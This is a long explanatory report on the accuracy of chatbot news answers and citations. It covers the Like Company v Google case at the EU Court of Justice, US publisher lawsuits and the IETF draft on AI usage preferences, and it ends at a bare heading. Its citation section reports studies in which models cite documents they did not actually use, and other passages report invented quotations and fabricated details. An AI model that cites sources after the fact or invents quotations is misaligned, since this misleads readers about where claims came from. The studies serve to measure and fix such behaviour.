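Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The headline figure of 90% combines accuracy, bias and the choice of sources, so it isn't comparable with the EBU's 45%.

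These audits suggest that assistants now answer clear factual questions about the news much more reliably than the 2025 audit implies, but still credit sources inconsistently. Readers seldom check the sources themselves. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### Medical and legal answers

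SourceCheckup, a system that Wu and colleagues described in 2025, uses a language model to split medical answers into statements and compare each one with the pages it cites. The researchers ran it on answers to 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources didn't fully support.

About 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support, but nearly half of its answers had at least one such statement. Counting by answer, as the broadcasters' audit did, therefore gives a much higher failure rate than counting by statement.

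Legal research tools still hallucinate, even though they search curated databases instead of the open web. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of them in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database did so in 43%, so retrieval helped, but the tools could still cite a real case and misstate what the judge had decided.

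The models in both studies are now well out of date, so the percentages probably don't describe current products.

### Citations the model didn't use

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also helped cause the statement. This is the same distinction as the one between corroborative and contributive sources, applied to pages in a model's input instead of its training data.

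A model trained on the invented town's minutes might write from memory that the bridge closed on 3 March, then cite the minutes because they agree. That citation is enough for a reader who only wants to check the date. But if the archive later corrected the minutes to 5 March, the model might go on writing 3 March and citing them. The citation would also wrongly suggest that the model had just read the minutes and based its answer on them.

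Wallat and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Command R+, which its developer had trained to write cited answers. They collected its answers to questions about Wikipedia, took a short phrase for which it had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", and added the phrase to the end of another document. Then they asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when it was relevant and the model had cited it for something else.

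In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a control run in which they added nothing. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the plot summary.

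With relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set of web questions, compared with zero in the control. Other developers had trained three versions of the model to search, with rewards for correct answers. These versions did about the same or slightly worse, so rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to cite what it used.

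Part of the gap between 57% and 15% comes from the counting. Wallat and colleagues included only the new answers that repeated the phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total. Even if none of the other answers had cited the altered document, the rate among all new answers would still have been 36% to 40%. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the different models and ways of choosing phrases.

A citation that moves like this shows that the model picks citations by matching words. The answer didn't necessarily come from memory, because the model may have got the actor's name from the right article and then cited the wrong one.

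In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory instead of the retrieved passages. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and counted how often the model still wrote the original. Across six small open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four largest models cited sources for 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as for claims that came from the passages.

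These rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. A model may normally answer from the passages and use its memory only when they look wrong. The test therefore can't measure how often models rely on memory when the passages agree with what they memorized, which is probably the usual situation.

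In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model instead gave both the date in the passage and the date from its training, and wrote that the source seemed to be mistaken. This is better for a reader than either date alone.

Abbas and colleagues also tried an automatic checker, a model that judges whether one text implies another. It did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explanation doesn't fit their experiment very well, because none of the 35 passages cited for Qwen2.5-7B's remembered claims contained the date in the answer. The checker seems to have missed the wrong dates. The explanation does hold in ordinary use, when the cited page agrees with the claim, and even a checker that judged support perfectly would pass the citation.

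Another approach is to examine the model's internal signals. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identifies components that influence when a model cites a document and describes adjusting them to add missing citations or suppress false ones.

### Quotations copied by software

When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed quotations to the union, the city council and the union's leader. The BBC's reviewer couldn't find the union's or the council's quotation anywhere. In the leader's quotation, Perplexity had changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

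A developer can rule out this kind of error by not letting the model write quotations. The system numbers every sentence in the retrieved documents, the model outputs only a number, and ordinary software copies the sentence. If the model outputs the number for sentence 14 of the minutes, the reader sees the clerk's exact words, or no quotation if there is no such sentence. Anthropic has offered developers a feature along these lines since 2025.

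Another method lets the model write the quotation but restricts it at each step to tokens that continue some passage in the source, as generative retrieval does with document identifiers. GopherCite, built by Menick and colleagues in 2022, works this way.

Exact copying guarantees only the wording. An exact quotation from the 2006 article about the Oxford vaccine trial would have misled readers just as Copilot's paraphrase did. The audit also found assistants using satire as a factual source, and quoting it exactly wouldn't have prevented that error. If the next sentence of the minutes recorded that the council reopened the bridge a week later, quoting only the closure would falsely suggest that the bridge stayed closed that spring. Showing the sentences on either side would fix that case, but not one where the correction is in another document.

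The order of quotations can imply a claim that appears in no source. If "The flood of January 1962 was the worst in sixty years" comes directly before the sentence about the cracked pier, most readers will assume that the flood caused the cracks. A checker that compared each quotation with its source would find nothing wrong, because every word is authentic.

The source may be false or promotional. In an example from Menick and colleagues, a model asked what drinking Red Bull gives you can answer "wings" and support it with an exact quotation from the manufacturer. Quoting more text also makes permission more important, an issue in *Like Company v Google*.

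### Answers or lists of results

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already arguing about whether written answers should replace lists of search results. In *Rethinking Search* (2021), Metzler and colleagues at Google pointed out that a search engine only refers people to documents that may contain an answer, but most people would prefer to ask an expert. The paper called the language models of the time dilettantes because they wrote fluently but had no real expertise and couldn't justify what they wrote. It proposed replacing the index with a single model that had learned both the language and the individual documents, and that could write an expert's answer, cite its sources and describe more than one point of view.

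Shah and Bender replied in *Situating Search* (2022), objecting in part that language models produce plausible text without understanding it. They also argued that even an accurate system could do harm, because people also search to learn a subject, work out what to ask, and compare sources. A list of results lets them see who is behind each claim, while a single answer hides the choice of sources and makes a disputed question look settled.

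Metzler and colleagues correctly predicted what people would want, but they were wrong about the design, since products have mostly kept the index and put a model on top of it. Citations partly meet Shah and Bender's objection because readers can follow them to the sources. But three in four users don't open them, so they do little to help people compare sources. The broadcasters' audit also supports Shah and Bender's worry about hidden choices, since 58% of the 108 sources that ChatGPT cited in its answers for Radio-Canada were Wikipedia pages.

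Lists of results have a weakness too, because they leave the reader to spot bad sources. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. The test used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

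The better format probably depends on the question. Journalists in the 2025 audit found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. The World Cup question has one short answer, and a list of ten pages would only delay it. People who ask about Orbán need to know who calls him a dictator and why others disagree, so Shah and Bender have the stronger case there.

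## Like Company v Google and chatbots that retrieve news articles

A news site that depends on advertising loses income when people read a chatbot's answer instead of visiting the site, even if the answer is accurate and cites it. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over such answers, and its lawsuit became the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General, proposed that a chatbot may retrieve a news article and report its facts, but may not get around a paywall to reach it or follow its wording so closely that readers don't need the original.

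Advocates General advise the judges before they rule. Their opinions aren't binding, but the Court follows most of them, according to Kitson's *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). The judges were still deliberating in late November 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records.

### The dolphins and the invented pool

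Like Company runs several websites, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, a dream he had held for more than 20 years.

Someone later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise that article in Hungarian. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article mentioned neither a pool nor any critics. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

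Like Company complained that it lost traffic and advertising income because the summary was so thorough that the user had no reason to visit its site, according to Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026). It accuses Google of infringing its rights continuously from June 2023 to May 2024 through a chatbot first called Bard and then Gemini.

A regional court in Budapest paused the case and sent the Court of Justice four questions in April 2025:

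1. Does a chatbot make an article available to the public when its answer displays some of the article's text?
2. Does training a language model on articles count as reproducing them?
3. If it does, is the training allowed under the EU's exception for text and data mining?
4. If a user's prompt quotes or refers to an article and the answer displays some of it, has the chatbot's provider reproduced the article?

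The Court of Justice will interpret EU law, and the Hungarian court will then apply that interpretation to the dispute.

### The publishers' right and the mining exception

Like Company relies on a right that the EU created for press publishers in 2019, in Article 15 of its directive on copyright in the digital single market. It doesn't claim copyright in its articles. Copyright in an article normally starts with the journalist and protects original writing, while the publishers' right belongs to the company that brings out the publication and is meant to protect the money and work that went into producing it.

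The right lets publishers based in the EU control whether internet companies copy their press publications or make them available to the public online. It doesn't cover facts, hyperlinks, individual words or "very short extracts", and the directive gives no word limit for such extracts. The right lasts two years, counted from the start of the year after publication, so for the dolphin article it expired at the end of 2025. Like Company can still sue over uses before then.

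Article 4 of the directive contains the exception for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse digital text and data to generate information such as patterns or trends. Anyone may copy works for this purpose, even for profit, if they have lawful access to the works and the owner hasn't opted out. Owners of material on the web have to opt out in a form that software can read.

### Training

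*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training because they were hypothetical, as nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. It also concludes that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, so the publishers' right doesn't apply to it.

He still answered both questions, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. In his view, training a model on protected works involves copying them, but the mining exception generally allows this. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German summary for software professionals, describes the limits he set. Developers can't take text from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection, and they have to respect opt-outs. He accepted robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors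 which pages to leave alone, as a valid way to opt out. A sentence in a site's terms of use might also be enough if current software can reliably interpret it.

Other lawyers doubt that training counts as mining. In an article on IP Stars, a directory of intellectual property lawyers, one law firm argues that mining means identifying patterns in data, whereas a generative model is meant to produce new output. The directive's definition is broad enough to answer this objection, since it covers any automated analysis that generates information, not only patterns. The exception is harder to apply to a finished model that can reproduce a work, and the Munich court refused to do so in GEMA's case over song lyrics.

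### Copies made during retrieval

Szpunar thought the Court should focus on Gemini's answers. Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Google calls grounding, to answer from current web pages. Szpunar considered this an online use of the articles, so he thought the publishers' right applied.

Retrieval can involve technical copies of an article that the user never sees, for instance when the system places the article's text in the model's input. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), whether the publisher's reproduction right covers such a use depends on how the chatbot got the article and how much of the article's expression appears in the answer.

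A chatbot can infringe the right just by getting around a paywall or another effective barrier to access or scraping, so even an answer that contains only facts could be the product of an infringement. If the site is open and the answer contains only facts, the technical copies do not infringe the right. This is more generous to developers than the Third Circuit's ruling that ROSS's internal copies infringed copyright even though its customers never saw them.

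It is less clear what happens if a chatbot ignores robots.txt. Szpunar accepts the file as an opt-out from training, but it is only a request and can't block bots, so a court might not regard it as an effective barrier.

### When an answer copies an article

An answer on its own infringes the reproduction right if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, and reuses enough of it that the reader no longer needs the original. Borrowing a single recognisable phrase is therefore not enough if the reader still needs the article, and a summary of the facts that borrows none of the article's expression doesn't infringe even if it replaces the article. Rijo reports that paraphrasing doesn't by itself make an answer lawful.

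One such answer isn't normally enough for the right of making available, because the article's expression has to be recognisable "systematically" in the answers to questions about it. Since a chatbot can word its answer differently each time, a publisher would probably have to ask about the same article many times and keep the results.

The test doesn't deal with most of the harm that Like Company complains of. Someone who asks about dolphins in Lake Balaton probably wants to know who plans to bring them and where. A chatbot can answer that with two sentences of plain fact, in which case the publisher loses the reader and has no claim. Szpunar justifies this by arguing that the right protects the investment in a publication and shouldn't give anyone a monopoly on the news. The alternative would be worse, because the first outlet to report a plan could stop everyone else from mentioning it.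 The judges in the Google Books case made the same choice when they accepted that a snippet showing the year of Roosevelt's illness might cost a biographer a sale.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Hungarian court had described the dispute as being about text "partially identical" to a publisher's website. But Szpunar thought the dolphin summary, the only example Like Company produced, didn't appear to meet his test. Rijo quotes him as noting "a series of statements finding no basis in that publication", such as the size of the pool. Gemini can't have copied details of a pool from an article that didn't mention one. Its mistakes misinformed the user and misrepresented the publisher, but they also made it harder to show that Google had copied anything.

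The example is also unusual because the user asked for a summary of one particular article, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) pointed out. Such a request makes close paraphrase more likely. A general question about the dolphins might lead a chatbot to combine information from several sites, which would make any one article's expression harder to recognise.

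### Who makes the copy, and whether publishers agreed to it

A user asked for the summary of the dolphin article and software wrote it, so Google didn't choose to summarise that article. If the law treated the user as the person who made the copy, a publisher would have to pursue thousands of readers, most of whom it couldn't identify.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are an inherent part of its business model, or if it hasn't taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. He thought Google seemed to have taken such measures, so it might escape responsibility even if an occasional answer involved such a use.

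According to KIberblick, the opinion doesn't specify the measures. KIberblick suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and comparing answers with their sources. The comparison would have to detect close paraphrases as well as matching words.

Google also argued that a publisher that leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use in chatbots. Szpunar rejected this, mainly because Google uses the same bots to collect pages for its search engine and its chatbot (quoted in Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). A publisher that blocks them may lose its place in the search results, so leaving a site open is weak evidence of what the publisher wants.

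Advocate General Szpunar took a similar view in a Belgian case two weeks later. An internet company's reuse of an article that the publisher has already put online is a separate act covered by the publisher's right, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). He added that publishers must remain free to refuse such uses or to allow them without payment.

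Under Szpunar's test, a chatbot doesn't need consent to take facts from an open site. Rejecting implied consent therefore helps publishers only when an answer reuses an article's expression.

### Three answers about a bridge

Suppose Alder Bridge in the invented town had closed this week instead of in 1962, and the local newspaper's website had reported it like this:

"Tom Hale has walked over Alder Bridge to buy his bread for sixty years. Yesterday he stood at the barrier with an empty bag. Engineers had found cracks in the north pier overnight, and by dawn the council had closed the bridge, separating the two halves of the town."

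Someone asks a chatbot what happened to the bridge. If the site is open to bots, Szpunar's test would probably give these results:

| Output | Text | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Link with a short extract | "cracks in the north pier", with a link to the report | Allowed: the right doesn't cover links or very short extracts |
| Summary of facts | "The council closed Alder Bridge yesterday because engineers had found cracks in a pier." | Allowed, even if nobody visits the site |
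| Close paraphrase | "Tom Hale, who has crossed Alder Bridge for his bread for sixty years, was left at the barrier yesterday holding an empty bag. After cracks turned up in the north pier during the night, the council had split the town in two by morning." | Probably an infringement |

The paraphrase never repeats more than four words in a row from the report, but it keeps Hale, the bread, the empty bag and the divided town in the same order. Anyone may repeat the fact of Hale's walk, but the newspaper chose to open with him and to delay the cracks until the third sentence, and the paraphrase copies both choices. A reader who has seen the paraphrase has no reason to open the report.

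If the chatbot had bypassed a paywall to retrieve the report, its summary of the facts would no longer be legally safe. A chatbot that retrieved the same facts from an open site could lawfully publish an identical sentence, so the answer alone would not show whether the provider had infringed the right.

A search engine that quoted the whole passage under the newspaper's name would be in a worse legal position than the chatbot that summarised the facts. The passage is 44 words long, which may be too long for a "very short extract", and it gives the reader almost everything in the report. Yet the quotation is much easier to check and credits the newspaper more clearly than the summary does. An operator who wants to avoid the publishers' right therefore has a reason to rewrite news instead of quoting it, even though Gemini invented a pool when rewriting.

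### Objections from both sides

The European Publishers Council wants the law to distinguish permission to index a page for search from permission to write an answer that replaces the page. Its executive director, Angela Mills Wade, told Reuters, in the story that Kitson carries, that publishers "should not have to choose between search visibility and protecting their rights". Google welcomed what Szpunar wrote about training and said that Gemini learns patterns of language to create original output "rather than replicating content". It also pointed to the opt-out controls it gives publishers. Google's remark about patterns describes training, not retrieval, in which the system gives the model the article itself.

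Schrepel, a scholar of competition law, disputes Szpunar's claim that his test leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. He argues that bargaining strength depends on what each side loses without a deal. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing most of its readers, while Google can write its answer from another site. Schrepel counts 34 points in Szpunar's opinion that rest on claims about the market, 18 of them without a source, and notes that the opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between Google and publishers since 2020.

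This objection is strong for news that several outlets report. The Stanford test supports it, since the chatbots answered most questions about BBC stories correctly while usually citing other sites. The objection is weaker for exclusive reporting, because if only one site has interviewed Kozsó about his dolphins, a chatbot that can't read that site has nothing to summarise until someone else repeats the story.

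Academics had already disagreed about the case before the opinion. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by a group of copyright scholars, warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which multinationals, mostly from outside Europe, would offer AI as a paid service. Questions such as whether creators had consented and how to share the revenue would remain unresolved. The society also worried that the Court might misunderstand a fast-changing technology.

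The March 2026 hearing gave some grounds for that worry. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026) complained that Szpunar had used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably there, even though an answer written from the live web may have no connection with the training data. His written opinion, however, separates training from retrieval and reaches a different conclusion on each.

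Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, disclose funding from Google and take positions that would help it. They argue that training isn't in itself reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and doesn't store protected expression. They also argue that a retrieved summary falls outside the publishers' right if it paraphrases within the limit of "very short extracts". Their first argument is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. The second is more persuasive, but it wouldn't protect a paraphrase that matches the article in length. By contrast, *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may involve reproduction and that publishing a chatbot's output may count as communicating works to the public.

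### Retrieved answers in American courts

The United States has no separate right for press publishers, so American publishers sue for copyright infringement, and AI companies can raise fair use as a defence. In its May 2025 report on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office expected that training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative. It considered retrieval-augmented generation less likely to be transformative when a system summarises or abridges the works it retrieves, such as news articles, instead of providing links. Courts don't have to follow the report, which the Office issued as a pre-publication version.

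American law also treats the hidden copies differently. Under Szpunar's test, copying an open article into a model's input needs no permission if the answer reports only facts. In the United States, that copy may need its own fair use defence, even if the answer contains nothing that copyright protects.

The clearest early ruling on retrieved summaries came in a case against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. More than a dozen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and the Guardian, sued it in New York in February 2025. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that they only restated facts, but Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025. She found that the summaries the publishers gave as examples went well beyond facts, and that some of them used an article's wording or followed its organisation and style. Her reasoning is close to Szpunar's distinction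 between facts and recognisable expression. She was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, so she didn't consider fair use.

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, has attracted more of these lawsuits. Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued it in October 2024. In August 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss that case or move it to California, but she ruled only on where it should be heard, not on copyright. Encyclopaedia Britannica sued in September 2025, and *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* in December 2025. Dow Jones pointed out in its complaint that Perplexity had invited its users to "skip the links". In a European court, that slogan would be useful evidence that replacing articles was part of the company's business model.

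The American publishers also object to false text that appears under their names. According to the complaint against Cohere, when asked for a Guardian article about survivors of the attack on Israel's Nova music festival, Cohere's model mixed in details of a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia and presented the result as the Guardian's work. The publishers sued over this under trademark law, and Judge McMahon let that claim proceed as well. The EU press publishers' right covers only what a chatbot takes from an article, so it gives Like Company no claim over the invented pool.

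## The IETF draft that separates search from AI use

A news site may want search engines to list its articles but not want chatbots to rewrite them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working since January 2025 on a way for websites to tell automated visitors about such preferences.

Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Illyes* that in October 2026 Google said robots.txt files cover crawling, the automated collection of web pages, but not what a company does with the pages afterwards. The IETF's AI Preferences group wants to let websites state preferences about use as well. One of its two drafts defines the kinds of use, and the other explains how to put a preference in robots.txt.

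### Three categories

The latest version of the definitions is draft 08, from September 2026. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories:

- **AI training** means using a document to change the parameters of a generative model.
- **AI use** means giving a document to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly. This covers retrieval-augmented generation.
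- **Search** means using a document in an application whose main purpose is to select documents and direct people to them.

A website's owner can answer yes or no to each category, so an owner who wants only search would write "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y". If the owner leaves a category out, the preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson don't specify how a company should treat that. Writing search="n", with quotation marks, also makes the preference unknown.

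To fall in the search category, each result must link to the place the document came from, and any excerpts must help users judge whether the result is relevant. The category excludes summaries but allows translation and text-to-speech, so a search engine may show an excerpt in words that a language model produced.

A model that only ranks documents doesn't count as generative, even if it writes out reasons for its ranking. The definition depends on what people use a model for, because many rerankers are language models that could also write essays. If it depended on what the model could do, a search engine that showed only links could still count as generative AI. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) also record participants' concern that the definition could cover spam filters and other harmless classifiers.

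The draft's definition of a generative model excludes any model used for ranking, without the word "only". Read literally, this could exempt a chatbot's model if a search engine also uses it for ranking. The editors probably didn't intend this, since the definition of AI training does include the word "exclusively".

### One statement applied to five systems

Suppose the invented town's council puts its minutes online with the statement "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y".

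| System | What it does with the minutes | Does the statement allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Indexes the words and shows a link and an excerpt | Yes |
| Embedding search | Computes embeddings and shows a link and an excerpt | Yes |
| Language model as a reranker | Compares the minutes with the query and outputs a position in the list | Yes, if only the search application uses the output |
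| Search page with a written summary | Lists the minutes and writes a paragraph from them | The link is allowed, but the summary isn't |
| Chatbot that browses | Fetches the minutes and writes an answer from them | No |

Keyword search involves no generative model, so the first two answers don't affect it. Its excerpts are less straightforward. The excerpt "Cracks in the north pier" helps a searcher see that the minutes are relevant, but it also tells them why Alder Bridge closed. The draft sets no maximum length for excerpts, so a search engine's operator could argue that even a long one is there to show relevance.

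An operator might use a model such as GritLM, which can produce both embeddings and text, for embedding search. The search permission overrides the other two answers, so the operator can use GritLM to embed the minutes. But the operator can't train GritLM on the minutes if GritLM also writes answers for a chatbot.

The reranker may write reasons for its choices internally, but showing users a line such as "ranked first because the engineer found cracks" would probably count as a summary.

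A search engine that writes summaries has to keep the minutes out of the summary model's input while listing them below the summary. The model could still use a newspaper's website to explain the closure, if the newspaper allows it.

Whether the council's refusal applies to the chatbot depends on who supplies the document. If a resident pastes in the text of the minutes, it doesn't apply. Keller and Thomson leave open whether pasting a link has the same effect. At the April meeting, a participant worried that people could use links to get around a site's controls.

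### From input to output, and partly back

Keller and Thomson's first version, *Proposal for an Opt-Out Vocabulary* (2025), covered text and data mining, AI training and generative AI training, but had no category for search. By July 2025 the draft had added categories for search and "AI use", which then meant using a document as input to any trained model.

Critics thought this covered too much. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), an update from the organisation where Keller works, describes fears that publishers could gain control over accessibility tools and other uses that copyright had never let them restrict. Supporters answered that publishers wanted to control how AI systems use their work, and that such uses would be central to new business models. The two sides couldn't agree, and in August the group's chairs told the editors to remove the category. Open Future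 thought rightsholders probably cared more about it than about training, which many believed had already harmed them.

Participants also objected to the rest of the draft. When the chairs asked for final comments in September, so many participants raised fundamental objections that the IETF group reported in its slides that the last call "has failed". One objection, explained in IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), is that AI is a technique, so refusing it is a little like refusing to let anyone process a page with the programming language Python. Search engines use AI at many stages even when their users see only a list of links.

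At a meeting in Zürich that autumn, participants tried defining the categories by what users see. "AI output" covered any use of a document to generate output for a system's users. Search was the special case in which the output linked to the source and showed only verbatim excerpts. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) reports that companies with both AI models and search engines had argued for this approach, which left them free to use any model internally.

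The approach also helps publishers, because they can see a results page but not what a company has put into a model's input. It is close to the distinction between excerpts and generated answers, whatever technology produces them.

Draft 08 still defines search mainly by the output, but it again defines AI use by the input, now limited to generative models. Internal uses that never reach a user, which the Zürich version deliberately left out, could therefore count as AI use again. The draft also drops the word "verbatim" from the search category. In April 2026, 75% of those who voted wanted to remove it, mainly to allow translation and other accessibility features. Removing it makes the category more useful to people who can't read the original, but harder to police, since a poor translation can change the meaning of an excerpt.

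### Training a model for search

A search permission includes permission to train models on the documents, provided that the models and their outputs are used only for search. The combination "train-ai=n, search=y" therefore means no training except for search.

This arrangement came out of the Zürich meeting, after participants pointed out that a site could allow search but refuse the training that search relies on. Representatives of a search company said they have a strong need to train on indexed pages even for traditional search. Open Future, by contrast, had argued in August 2025 that a site should be able to allow indexing and retrieval without letting anyone use its pages to train or improve the system.

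The search companies' argument is only partly convincing. An embedding model can rank a page it never trained on, so a search engine doesn't need to train on every page it lists. But if many sites refused to allow training, the model would have fewer examples of how people write about those sites' subjects, and its rankings would probably get worse. The effect might be greatest for those sites, especially if they use unusual vocabulary.

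In April 2026 a participant warned that companies could train general models on publishers' work under the guise of search. The condition that the model serve only search is meant to prevent this, but a large company could find it hard to meet. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports Google's argument that letting publishers refuse fine-tuning of the models behind its AI search features could harm ranking where it also used those models to rank results. Under draft 08, a search permission wouldn't cover training such a shared model. The Competition and Markets Authority thought Google could reduce the risk to ranking and that the benefits of giving publishers this control outweighed the costs.

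The draft doesn't help a publisher in the position of Thomson Reuters, whose headnotes ROSS used to train a search tool. "Train-ai=n" doesn't apply to a model that only ranks documents, so the publisher would have to opt out of search or rely on copyright law.

### A draft without consensus or enforcement

Keller and Thomson warn that the contents of draft 08 don't reflect consensus, in whole or in part. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group planned to finish in August 2025, then moved the date to August 2026. It missed both dates. Draft 08 was still the latest version on 28 November 2026, and it expires on 18 March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

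The group is closest to agreement on training. Alissa Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that by early November the group had made progress on defining training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. It was still arguing about AI use, the category that matters most for chatbots that retrieve articles.

Even after the standard is finished, a company that receives a preference could choose whether to follow it, and a contract between the company and the website could override it. The preferences might still have legal force. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation that took part in the April meeting, thinks a statement in robots.txt would be enough to opt out of the EU's exception for text and data mining. Most of the largest American and European model developers have also signed an EU code of practice that commits them to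 respect such preferences.

That prospect worries people who depend on automated access to the web. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), Noble (2026) defends crawling as the basis of tools that find, preserve and analyse online information. In 2025, some participants made a related argument against the AI use category, warning that lawmakers could turn voluntary preferences into obligations. Open Future replied that the EU code applies only to training, which shows that regulators can adopt part of a vocabulary without the rest.

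### What websites can do now

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal for keeping pages out of AI training. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes that a site write `__usage_ai-training` in robots.txt where it would normally name a crawler, then list the pages it wants to withhold. One entry would apply to every participating company. Kelley works for Anthropic, and the proposal has no formal standing at the IETF.

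No company had started reading the signal when it was announced. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start in early 2027. Anthropic has begun the work but has not given a date, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months".

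Alissa Cooper points out that the proposal has no equivalent signal for search, even though its backers include the two companies that hold almost the entire web search market. They could have made it just as easy to permit search while refusing training.

| Control | Effect on training | Effect on written answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | Refuses training of Gemini models | Keeps pages from grounding answers in Gemini's apps, but not in Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode | Available |
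| Google's Search generative AI control | None | Keeps a site's content and links out of AI features in Google Search | Limited to selected sites in July 2026 |
| Cloudflare's Content Signals | States a preference | States a preference | Available, but Google hadn't agreed to follow it at launch |
| Shared training signal | Refuses training at participating companies | None at most companies, but Google will also apply it to Gemini grounding | Expected from early 2027 |

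Google-Extended is an entry in robots.txt (Rijo, *Explaining Google-Extended*, 2026). A separate setting covers AI Overviews, the written summaries above Google's results, and AI Mode, its conversational search. Google began testing that setting in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*. To get roughly the effect of "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y" at Google, a site with access to that setting has to use both controls and still allow Google's ordinary crawler.

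The match isn't exact. Google's *Search generative AI control* states that excluding a site doesn't affect its ranking elsewhere in Search, but Google may still use the site's content to help its systems understand language. Exclusion also removes links to the site from the AI features, and Google warns that content from other sites may look similar. A publisher can therefore lose its link while the same story appears in the summary, drawn from another site.

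Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for many sites, offers three signals much like the IETF's categories. Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare Tries To Give Sites A Way To Block Google AI Overviews* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said Google had not committed to following them. He thought ignoring the signals could give publishers grounds to sue.

### The UK's requirements on Google

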